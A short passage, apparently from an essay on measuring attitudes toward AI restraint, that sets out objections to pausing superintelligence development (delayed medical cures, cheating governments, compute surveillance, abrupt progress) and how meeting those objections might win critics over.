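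Delay would also harm patients if AI would otherwise have found treatments sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Others fear that a ban would give the lead to whichever government was most willing to cheat, or that enforcing it would require intrusive surveillance of computing. A pause could also make progress more abrupt if chips and ideas accumulated and developers then used them all at once. Supporters of restraint answer that a mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible, while a delayed treatment would still help later patients.

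These objections matter for measurement because they indicate what would win the critics over. Someone worried about small companies might accept restraint if those companies were exempt, and someone worried about China might accept it if inspectors could verify compliance in both countries. A critic who rejected restraint even on those terms would be disputing whether the norm should bind anyone.
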